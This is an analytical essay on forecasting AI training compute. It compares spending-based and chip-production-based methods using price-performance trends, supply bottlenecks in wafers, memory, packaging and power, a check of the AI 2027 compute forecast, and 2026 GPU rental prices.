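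Number formats still affect the series a little. Halving the width of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, but Nvidia's B300, the chip in GB300 systems, runs about 3.1 times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Its TPP is therefore over 50% higher if you rate it in 4-bit. Epoch AI's rating of the GB300 (2.33, against 1.76 for the GB200) probably reflects this higher 4-bit figure. If so, rating the GB300 in 8-bit would lower the average for late 2025 by about a fifth, and that average would be fairer for a developer whose training runs need 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

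Google's and Amazon's chips appear to offer much more computing power per dollar than Nvidia's. In late 2025 Google's TPU v6e scored 5.88 and Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.38, against 2.33 for Nvidia's GB300. Part of the gap comes from how price is defined. Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, so its prices include its own large profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and Epoch AI uses their procurement cost, which is the production cost plus the manufacturing partner's smaller margin. This is a reasonable way to estimate what Google gets for its money, but an outside customer would pay more. If Google charged twice its procurement cost, the v6e would score 2.9, not far above the GB300.

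So far this has had little effect on the average. The v6e accounted for 6% of spending in the second quarter of 2025 and 19% of the computing power, and doubling its price would have lowered that quarter's average by only 6%. But the effect grows with Google's share, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The average can therefore improve when buyers change supplier, even if no chip gets better or cheaper that year. It can also get worse when buyers shift to a slower chip, such as the H20 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules. The H20 scores only 0.32, and it accounted for about a tenth of spending at the start of 2025.

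### Longer records

In Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) analysed 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or 32% growth a year. The doubling time was 2.1 years for chips commonly used in machine-learning research and nearly three years for the top chips at any given time. A later hardware study, summarised by Longterm Wiki, also found a doubling time of 2.1 years. These estimates weight every chip model equally, regardless of sales, so they describe the chips available rather than the chips the industry bought.

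Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that such studies give too much weight to seldom-used hardware and handle Tensor Cores badly. Tensor Cores are the parts of Nvidia's chips that specialise in multiplying matrices, which is most of what AI models do. Their own data cover 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Among the top performers of each year, 16-bit speed grew 68.7% a year and the launch price grew 22.7%. Speed per dollar therefore grew about 37% a year (1.687 / 1.227), doubling every 2.2 years. The prices aren't adjusted for inflation, so the comparable Epoch AI figure is 45%.

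Even the 37% includes gains that may not recur. Nvidia's chips had no dedicated 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use the 32-bit speed for earlier years. Adding 16-bit hardware and then Tensor Cores raised performance roughly tenfold. Spread over eighteen years, that is nearly 14% a year, and without it the growth per dollar would have been closer to 20%. It's hard to know whether to exclude this gain. Chip designers have found one large gain after another, and excluding each as a special case would make any history look slow. But the move from general-purpose arithmetic to matrix units happens only once, so the next gain has to come from something else.

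A five-year projection depends a good deal on which record it uses. Price-performance rises fourfold over that period if it doubles every 2.5 years, 4.9-fold if it grows 37% a year, and 7.3-fold if it grows 49% a year.

### From the chip to the data centre

All these series include only the price of the chip, but a company also has to pay for the rest of the server, the building, the cooling and the electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for 60% of its total cost of ownership, which combines the up-front and running costs.

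By a rough calculation, a dollar of data-centre spending buys only about half the computing power that the chip-only series suggests. A B300 is rated at 1.1 kilowatts. If each chip accounts for about 2 kilowatts of the site's capacity, counting cooling and other equipment, one gigawatt supports 500,000 chips and the up-front cost is $76,000 per chip. The chip itself costs about $40,000, judging from Epoch AI's ratings.

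The growth rate of computing power per dollar needs less correction for costs outside the chips than the level does. Most of those costs depend on how much electricity the site can supply, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of top chips grew 55% a year per watt, faster than it grew per dollar. If a watt of capacity still costs the same to build, the cost of the building and cooling needed for each FLOP has fallen at least as fast as the cost of the chips. This would change if electricity connections or power equipment became much more expensive.

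Counting arithmetic also leaves out memory. Running a trained model, called inference, involves moving a lot of stored numbers, and a fast chip is of little use if it sits idle until they arrive. Among the top Nvidia chips, the speed at which memory supplies data, per dollar, grew only 5.6% a year. Over eighteen years it grew less than threefold, while 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew roughly three hundredfold.

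*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which adds memory and communication between chips to the usual FLOP/s. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to a Russian news report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this measure, one GB300 is worth eight H200s, which are H100s with more and faster memory.

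Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6x (90% interval 4.2–5.1x), while their peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. A forecaster who used only FLOP/s to estimate how many AI agents the world can run would have missed more than half of the past year's increase.

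I wouldn't project the 4.6x forward, though. The index uses calculated throughput, and in a check with a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half of the calculated figure. The jump from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. By the same calculation, the step from the GB300 to the VR200, part of Nvidia's next platform, is about 2.2x. The index also doesn't account for price. Even if a GB300 cost twice as much as an H200, it would offer four times the inference capacity per dollar, so inference has probably been getting cheaper faster than the price-performance series implies. FLOP/s is still the right unit for estimating training compute, because the published figures for training runs are in FLOP.

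### Two laws for projecting costs

Forecasters have two standard rules for extending a record of falling costs. The original Moore's law was about the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled roughly every two years. *Transformative AI and Compute* stresses that this fixes neither the speed of a chip nor its price. Researchers who study many technologies use a generalised version, in which cost falls by a constant percentage a year:

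**cost(t) = cost(0) × e^(−μt)**

Here the cost is the price of one unit of computing power, the inverse of price-performance, and μ is the rate at which that cost declines. If price-performance grows 49% a year, μ is 0.40.

Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed in 1936 that cost depends on experience, measured by everything the industry has produced so far:

**cost(t) = B × X(t)^(−w)**

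X is cumulative production, B is a constant and w measures how quickly the industry learns. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.3, each doubling cuts the cost by 19%.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these two rules and four others on 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the early part of a technology's record, used it to predict later costs and compared the predictions with the actual costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's law was almost as accurate.

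The two laws nearly tied because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If X grows at a constant logarithmic rate g, then under Wright's law cost falls at the constant rate w × g, which is Moore's law with μ = w × g. The data therefore contained few cases in which the laws' predictions differed, so we can't learn much from the test about which law to use when they do. The fit also doesn't show that production causes costs to fall, since a lower price leads customers to buy more.

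For AI chips the difference could soon become important, because their production has grown at a pace that can't last. Suppose cumulative production has been growing 2.5x a year, the recent growth rate of the computing power sold each quarter. Matching 49% annual growth in price-performance then requires a w of 0.44, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 26%. The two laws give the following improvements in price-performance over five years.

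| Annual production from now on | Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5x a year | 7.3x | 7.3x |
| Grows 1.5x a year | 7.3x | 3.0x |
| Stays flat | 7.3x | 1.8x |

In the last row, the results under Moore's law and Wright's law differ by a factor of four. A forecaster who assumes that spending levels off in 2028 while chips keep improving 49% a year is using Moore's law, perhaps without noticing. Under Wright's law, a slowdown in spending both shrinks the budget and reduces how much computing power each dollar buys, compared with what it would otherwise have bought.

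Wright's law is plausible here because Nvidia pays for its research out of its sales, and a larger market supports more frequent and more specialised designs. Moore's law is also plausible, because AI chips use manufacturing methods that the industry also develops for phones and ordinary computers, and that work would continue if AI spending stopped growing. I suspect the true figure lies between the two columns, so it makes sense to run both. Measuring X in computing power makes the calculation partly circular, because better chips then raise the "production" that is supposed to explain why chips got better. Counting chips or silicon wafers avoids this but gives a different w.

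Cotra's 2020 forecast instead combined specific sources of improvement. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that she expected a factor of 3 over about twenty years from better transistors, 6 from designing chips for deep learning, and 2 each from spreading research costs over more years, spreading the purchase price over more years, and manufacturing on a larger scale. Together these multiply to 144x, or 28% a year. The savings from spreading research costs and the purchase price appear only if technical progress slows, because chip designs then stay current for longer. This partly offsets a slowdown, and neither law includes it. Her model used a doubling time of 2.5 years and had price-performance level off after a millionfold improvement, by 2100. Such a ceiling makes little difference to a forecast for 2030.

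### How quickly the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how far a Moore's-law projection is likely to miss. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it falls by the average amount plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent, so a bad year isn't made up later. If K is the typical size of a shock, m the number of past changes from which the forecaster estimates the trend, and τ the number of periods ahead, the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of cost is about

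**K × √(τ + τ²/m)**

Inside the root, the τ term comes from future shocks and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, which repeats every year. On short horizons the forecast error grows with the square root of time. Once τ exceeds m, the trend error dominates and the forecast error grows almost in proportion to time. Farmer and Lafond tested this by making forecasts from past data for 53 technologies. After they allowed for correlation between one year's shock and the next, the forecast errors fit the predicted distribution well.

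Epoch AI's series covers twelve quarters, and the eleven changes between them have a standard deviation of about 0.096 in logarithms. When the simple formula is applied to a forecast five years ahead, τ is 20 quarters and the root is 7.5, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.72. The average quarterly change implies a 5.4-fold improvement over the five years, with a 90% range of about 1.5x to 20x. Compounding the published interval of 36–66% a year gives a much narrower range, 4.7x to 13x, because that interval covers uncertainty about the growth rate in 2023–2025 but not later changes in the rate. Even the wider range is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes independent shocks and the series had four large rises in a row.

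With shocks of the same size, using eighteen yearly changes instead of eleven quarterly ones would make the error five years ahead about a third smaller, but it means relying on years when Nvidia mostly sold graphics cards to gamers. The 37% from that longer record is close to the 40% between the first and last quarters of the recent one, so for a forecast to 2030 I would start from about 40% a year and treat 49% as somewhat optimistic.

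## Forecasting compute from chip production

A production-based forecast leaves budgets and prices aside and counts the chips that factories make:

**training compute = computing power per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share of chips used in the run × training time**

The area produced should include all AI chips still in service, and the result must be reduced because chips run below their peak speed. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives a full example. It was written to accompany AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5. In this forecast, the world has 18 million H100-equivalents from July 2025 to February 2026. The leading AI company has 9% of them and uses 40% of its share for training, or about 650,000. Running for eight months at 30% of their peak speed of 10¹⁵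 FLOP/s each, these perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Profit margins and shortages can raise a chip's price without changing its speed, so they don't affect this calculation. The next section discusses an online exchange about this difference between the two methods.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth in training compute at 4–5x a year since 2010, but the world's stock of AI compute has grown only about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. More and better chips therefore can't account for all of the growth. The rest has to come from developers using a larger share of the chips for one run, running them for longer or keeping them busier, and each of these has a limit.

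### Better chips and more chips

Larger chips are faster partly because they contain more silicon, and a forecast should count that part of the gain as growth in chip area. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip, two generations after the H100, to be six times as fast as the H100 after three years. But Rubin uses about 2.4 times as much silicon, so only a factor of 2.5 comes from better design and manufacturing, or 1.35x a year. A forecaster who multiplied the sixfold gain by the growth in chip area would count the extra silicon twice.

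The main source for the number of chips is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. It covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and most other makers from 2024, and converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Most of its 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the estimate.

The chip count still depends on dollar figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Nvidia and AMD chip counts by dividing each company's revenue among chip types and then dividing by an average price. An assumed price that is 10% too high makes the count about 9% too low. Nvidia's own totals partly show the size of the error. Nvidia reported selling 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If the price is off by the same percentage every year, the growth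 rate isn't affected, so the growth rate is more reliable than the count itself.

The computing power sold each quarter grew about 6x a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5x a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. Counting chips also shows how much of the growth comes from more chips and how much from better ones. Epoch AI attributes the recent doubling in the computing power of Google's TPU shipments to a 65% rise in the number of chips, to about 800,000, and a shift to more powerful models. That shift therefore raised the average computing power per chip by about 20%.

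Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. This matters little while sales grow 2.5x a year, because 60% of all the computing power ever sold is then less than a year old. It would matter much more if sales levelled off.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

An AI chip needs inputs from three production lines. TSMC, the Taiwanese company with about 90% of the world's advanced chipmaking, makes the logic circuits on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data to the logic quickly. TSMC then joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of any one input holds up the finished chip, so

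**chips made = the smallest of (wafers ÷ wafers per chip), (memory ÷ memory per chip) and (packaging ÷ packaging per chip)**

The scarcest of the three lines limits chip output, so a forecaster who averages the growth of all three will overestimate output. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the scarcest was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory, which should stay scarce through 2027.

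TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025, based on the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. It grew 2.6x in 2024 and 1.9x in 2025.

Sales of HBM rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. US export controls also gave American chip designers a one-time gain by largely shutting Chinese buyers out of the market, which freed memory for others. By May 2026 all three manufacturers had effectively sold out, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Newer chips also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200, and does roughly 2.5 times the arithmetic, so each gigabyte supports only about a fifth more computing power.

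Advanced wafers have been easier to get. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of the world's supply in 2025, so they could outbid the makers of phones and PCs. But if AI's demand for wafers doubles annually and capacity grows 15% a year, as Dean estimates, AI's share would reach 21% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 63% in 2028, and its demand would exceed the entire supply in 2029. Growth in AI chip production would then have to slow toward the rate at which manufacturers add wafer capacity. Rubin may tighten supply sooner because it needs TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process.

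Forecasters can use production data to predict chip supply a few months ahead. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers finish a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before. Installing the chip in a data centre then takes more time.

### Power and buildings

Chips can contribute to a training run only if there is enough electricity to run them. By January 2026, the AI chips sold since 2022 needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). With cooling and other equipment, running them all would take about 20 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares AI's worldwide power draw in July 2026 to New York state's.

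The total power that AI data centres need isn't large compared with national grids. Dean projects that they will use 50 gigawatts in the United States in 2027, less than 4% of the country's generating capacity. The difficulty is supplying a gigawatt or more to one site within two years.

Epoch AI tracks the largest data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements, and finds that developers can build a gigawatt-scale site in about 2.1 years, though projects have ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Since August 2024 the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's Colossus 1 to 1.5 million at Colossus 2 in late 2026.

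Because construction takes long, most of the sites that could hold the record in early 2028 should already be visible. The largest that Epoch AI lists is Meta's Hyperion, which is expected to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If the past trend continued, the record would be between 5 and 6 million by then. Unless a developer expands a site faster than planned, the record will therefore grow more slowly than it has so far.

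Announced dates also slip. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass one gigawatt of total power between January and July 2026. A later Epoch AI ranking, which counts only the power for computing equipment, lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037, OpenAI's Abilene site at 824 and Meta's Prometheus at 676. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had clearly passed a gigawatt, and Abilene was probably close once cooling is added, but Prometheus and Microsoft's site near Atlanta still appeared to fall short. Delays of several months are large when the record doubles every seven months.

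### Lead times at each scale

The more compute a developer wants, the longer it has to wait. Epoch AI estimated these waits when OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute. The middle column shows how much one laboratory has to invest in compute before each constraint starts to apply.

| What the laboratory has to wait for | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
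| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI argues that growth in compute will slow because investors who are unsure of the returns will expand in steps, waiting to see what each step earns before paying for the next. The wait grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in scale. OpenAI's compute had been growing 2.2x a year, a rate at which a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Including the waits, which add up from one step to the next, moves that date to around 2035.

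The argument depends on investors waiting, but so far they often haven't. Anthropic found lenders for its $50 billion of infrastructure well before its revenue could pay for it, and OpenAI's compute bill has grown faster than the 2.2x a year in Epoch AI's calculation. Laboratories can also avoid the wait for a while by renting chips that other companies ordered earlier.

Data center lead times can shrink too, as Epoch AI acknowledges. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Epoch AI previously expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but its current list gives a date about two years earlier. The lead time for a new chip factory is harder to shorten. Construction alone takes about three years, permits can add more time, and the machines that print the circuits take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

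### Checking the AI 2027 forecast

Dean published the forecast in April 2025, so it can now be compared with more than a year of chip sales. Dean forecast that computing power would grow about 2.25x a year, multiplying 1.35x for better chips by 1.65x for chip area. The chip area figure was based on packaging and memory, which suppliers had planned to expand about 1.6x a year. Dean thought they would manage 2x, then divided that by 1.2 because the newest chips are harder to make.

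| | Chip area made, in H100-sized chips | Computing power per unit of area (H100 = 1) | H100-equivalents made, forecast | H100-equivalents sold, from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 million | 0.66 | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.90 | 5 million | about 5 million |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | about 14 million |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | about 35 million if growth stays at 2.5x |
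| 2027 | 25 million | 2.40 | 60 million | – |

The last column is a rough calculation. It adds up the quarterly estimates for 2023 and 2024, with part of the final quarter of 2024 filled in, and then applies the 2.7x growth that Epoch AI reports for 2025.

For 2023, which was already past when Dean wrote, the gap is mostly Google's. Dean's 1.2 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia are close to the 1.1 million in Epoch AI's data. But Dean assumed that Nvidia had only 60% of the market, with Google's TPUs making up most of the rest, and the data contain only about 0.2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs. (They omit AMD, Amazon and Huawei for that year, so the true total is somewhat higher.)

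The forecast for 2025 was about a fifth too low, which is within the uncertainty of the count. Dean expected a stock of 18 million by the end of 2025, and adding up the yearly sales gives about 21 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* announced just over 15 million in January 2026, which would make the forecast too high, but the Nvidia revenue behind that figure ran only to October.

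Dean seems to have underestimated the amount of silicon, since the forecast of computing power per unit of area was close. The four big designers used 12% of about 3.35 million advanced wafers in 2025. At Dean's figure of 28 H100-sized chips per wafer, that is about 11 million chips, compared with a forecast of 9 million. Dividing 14 million H100-equivalents by 11 million gives 1.27 per unit of area, close to the predicted 1.22. Packaging capacity, averaged over the year, roughly doubled, so without Dean's discount for manufacturing difficulty, the forecast growth would have been 1.35 × 2 = 2.7x, the same as the reported growth. The exact match is partly luck, but suppliers expanded faster than they had said they would, much as the cloud companies spent more than their guidance.

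Dean's electricity forecast was less accurate. It was 15 gigawatts for 2025, but the chips sold by January 2026 would need about 20, partly because they use more power per chip than Dean assumed. The forecast of the leading laboratory's compute costs was closer. The figure for 2025 was $16 billion, which matches OpenAI's reported cloud bill, and the figure for 2026 was $40 billion, a fifth below OpenAI's plan.

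The last factors in the formula are the hardest to check. Outsiders can photograph a data centre, but they can't tell from the photograph how much of the site is training a single model. Dean's scenario has a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP finished by February 2026, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The limits Epoch AI saw in 2024

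Epoch AI's 2024 report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI considered electricity and chip production the tightest constraints, and the supply of training data a looser and more uncertain one.

The power constraint has eased, though not enough for a run of that size at a single site. The report projected that one campus would get 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Colossus 2 reached the bottom of that range in 2026. If the run lasts eight months at 30% of peak speed, as Dean assumes, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes about 32 million H100-equivalents, 21 times as many as Colossus 2 has. They would draw 26 gigawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency. Even if efficiency improves 1.26x a year, the rate Dean uses, they would draw about 10 gigawatts in 2030, so a developer would probably have to split the run between several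 campuses.

Chip production looks less restrictive than it did. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the world will have about 140 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and the run would need less than a quarter of them. By 2030 the share would be much smaller, even with slower growth. Limited supplies of memory or wafers could still delay this, but only a severe shortage would rule out the run by itself.

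In 2024, the worry was that developers would run out of human writing to train on. Developers now also train models on text generated by other models, and through trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Dean forecasts that the leading company will spend about a fifth of its compute on generating training data, separate from the training itself. A shortage of human text would then appear in a forecast as a greater need for compute. That part of Dean's forecast is admittedly a guess, and it doesn't settle whether generated data can replace human writing at that scale.

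### How far ahead the count can see

The method works best when factory capacity, rather than demand, limits chip sales, as it has recently. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that by May 2026 demand for model output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If demand fell, manufacturers would make fewer chips than they could, and a forecast based on capacity would be too high.

In late 2026, a forecaster can estimate compute for early 2027 from wafers already in production and for 2028 from data centres already under construction. Supply can still rise somewhat above these limits, since AI companies can take wafers from phone makers or pay a memory supplier to expand.

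Companies must decide in 2026 or 2027 to build a factory that opens in 2031. Beyond the factories already planned, forecasters have no physical data, and chip output depends on how much manufacturers and their customers choose to invest, which depends on expected revenue. A forecast of chip production then implicitly becomes a forecast of spending again. Dean expects limited wafer supply to cut the growth of chip area after 2027 from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. With chips improving 1.35x a year, computing power sold would then grow 1.7x a year instead of the recent 2.5x, and after three years annual sales would be less than a third of what they would have been at the recent rate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* relies heavily on Dean's work for its projection to 2031, so agreement between the two adds little evidence about those later years.

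## Profit margins, shortages and the gap between the two forecasts

Spending-based and production-based forecasts describe the same chips, so for the world as a whole their results should be equal:

**spending × computing power per dollar = chip area produced × computing power per unit of area**

The two forecasts diverge when larger profit margins or scarcer parts raise a chip's price but not its speed. A forecaster who converts spending into computing power at the old price then overestimates how much computing power the money will buy.

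### How a margin changes price-performance

Gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. If a seller earns a margin m,

**price = cost / (1 − m)**

and therefore

**FLOP per dollar = FLOP per dollar of cost × (1 − m)**

At a 75% margin, a chip's price is four times its production cost. At 50% it is twice the production cost, so a fall from 75% to 50% halves the price. If chips were half the cost of a data centre before the fall, the data centre becomes a quarter cheaper and the same budget buys 1.33x as much. When price-performance grows 1.4x a year, that gain equals ln(1.33)/ln(1.4) = 0.86 years of progress, or about 10 months.

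This gain happens only once. A seller that gives up its entire 75% margin cuts its chip prices to a quarter, and then has no margin left to cut. Technical progress of 1.4x a year produces another fourfold gain about every four years. A change in margin therefore shifts the level of price-performance but not its long-run growth rate.

A change in the profit margin can still distort a measured growth rate. If the margin falls from 75% to 50% over three years, chip price-performance appears to grow 1.76x a year instead of 1.4x. A forecaster who extends the higher rate for ten years will overestimate the final level tenfold.

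A small increase in margin raises the price more when the margin is already high. Going from 20% to 25% adds 7% to the price, but going from 75% to 80% adds 25%. Margins also multiply along the supply chain. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that Nvidia bundled ordinary memory into its GB300 boards at a gross margin of about 75%, so customers paid about four dollars for each dollar Nvidia spent on memory. If the memory maker also earned 75%, memory that cost one dollar to produce would add sixteen dollars to the price of the board.

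### Nesov's slowdown and the reply to it

Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that repeating this decade's growth in training compute will take until about 2050. Commenters on the essay tested how much that prediction depends on profit margins.

Nesov starts from training compute that grows 3.55x a year, mostly because funding grows. He expects funding to stop sustaining that pace after about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, compute would then grow only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4x a year. Compute grows 2,000-fold in six years at 3.55x a year, but another 2,000-fold increase would take 22.5 years at 1.4x.

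A commenter counted chips instead, using the same growth factors as Dean's forecast, 1.35x a year for better chips and 1.65x for chip area. The commenter added another 1.5x for the rising share of the world's chips that goes into one training run. Together these factors give 3.3x a year (the commenter rounded to 3.4x), close to Nesov's figure. After the slowdown, the commenter expected yearly growth of 1.3x from chip area and 1.2x from better chips, with the share held constant, for a total of 1.56x a year. At that rate, the second factor of 2,000 would take 17 years.

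The commenter suspected that Nesov had assumed fixed profit margins, when margins should collapse once spending stops growing. But they added that this collapse would happen only once, and doubted that it explained the whole difference between the two forecasts.

Nesov replied with an estimate that a site with 100,000 H100s costs about $49,000 per chip, made up of $33,800 for the server, $10,200 for networking and $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power. Even on the deliberately extreme assumption that 90% of the server's price is profit, removing that profit would cut the total cost by only 62%. The same money would then buy 2.6x as much, which would take about 2.8 years off the 22.5. If margins fell quickly, the gain would arrive before 2030 and make the later slowdown look sharper. Elsewhere Nesov put Nvidia's margin at about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, and removing that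 would take off only ten months.

The difference between 1.56x and 1.4x compounds to a factor of 11 over 22 years. Margins can account for at most 2.6x of that, so most of the gap had another cause.

Much of it was Nesov's assumption that investment would stay flat. He reconsidered this by looking at the dot-com boom, whose largest projects cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. Nesov applied a similar increase to the $140 billion training systems he expects in 2028, and allowed a system in 2050 to absorb two years of a company's capex. That gives $840 billion, or growth of nearly 1.1x a year. Multiplied by 1.4x for price-performance, it comes to about 1.55x, and Nesov moved his date from 2050 to 2045. (The comparison has aged quickly. Amazon plans $220 billion of capex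 for 2026, roughly ten times the cost of the dot-com projects.)

The exchange settles that margins can't turn a long slowdown into a short one, but not whether the numbers behind the shared 1.55x are consistent. If chip area grows 1.3x a year while spending grows 1.1x, the cost of a finished system per unit of chip area has to fall 15% a year, or 17-fold from 2028 to 2045. Eliminating margins could account for a factor of 2.6. The rest would have to come from cheaper manufacturing, buildings and networking, yet Nesov doubts that silicon will get cheaper per unit of area, because wafers are becoming more complicated to make. The 1.55x figure could still be right if chips improve faster than the commenter expects and factories expand more slowly.

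Another participant questioned the 1.4x figure itself, arguing along the lines of Wright's law that hardware progress might nearly stop if spending on chips stopped growing. That would make the slowdown worse under both methods. Nesov defended 1.4x only as an anchor, saying the trend has outlasted many of the specific technologies that once sustained it.

### Rents in 2026

In Nesov's scenario, spending stalls while chips keep getting cheaper, but in 2026 spending has surged and the price of computing has risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks the price of one-year H100 contracts through a monthly survey of cloud companies and their customers. Its index rose 38% in five months, which cancels nearly a year of price improvement at 1.4x a year. The table adds figures from the data firm Silicon Data, reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), and the list prices of Nebius,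 which rents out AI chips, from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

| Chip and measure | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| H100, Silicon Data | just under $2 (January 2026) | between $2 and $3 (August 2026) |
| B200, Silicon Data | just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50–5.80 (August 2026) |
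| H100, Nebius list price | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 (October 2026) |
| B200, Nebius list price | $7.15 (September 2026) | $8.50 (October 2026) |
| B300, Nebius list price | $7.85 (September 2026) | $9.50 (October 2026) |

All the measures rise, but by different amounts. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from another data provider, Ornn. Rents in that data had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. The B200 figure is far above what Silicon Data showed in August. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median advertised price for the H100 was $3.53 an hour in the same week that transactions were at $2.74. A forecaster who starts a series with transaction prices and ends it with advertised prices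 could therefore record a 29% increase when rents had not changed.

None of these measures gives the average price a frontier laboratory pays. SemiAnalysis describes laboratories as the main customers for four- to five-year contracts. A laboratory that signed in 2024 keeps its old price until the contract ends, so its bill follows market rents with a long delay. However, it must pay current prices for its next expansion.

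The rise in rents for old chips surprised most of the industry. According to SemiAnalysis, people expected H100 rents to drop once the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived, but by early 2026 some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before. When old chips still bring in good rents, owners have reason to run them for longer. Running a chip for six years instead of four gives its owner 1.5 times as many total FLOP per dollar of purchase price. A shortage can therefore make computing better value for those who bought chips early, even as it becomes worse value for those who rent.

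### Nvidia's margin and the memory makers' margins

Nvidia's own margin explains little of the increase. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* shows a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter that ended in July 2026, up from 72.4% a year earlier. If costs had stayed the same, the higher margin would have raised prices by 10%.

Nishball and colleagues argued in May that Nvidia and TSMC were charging much less than their customers would pay. By their estimate, a watt of computing capacity cost $37.4 with GB300 systems and would cost $38.1 with the Rubin generation. Rubin more than doubles performance per watt, so at those prices it gives buyers roughly twice the computing power per dollar. But Nvidia had room to raise its margin, so a forecaster should not have assumed that the prices would last. By August, Nvidia had raised some of its prices.

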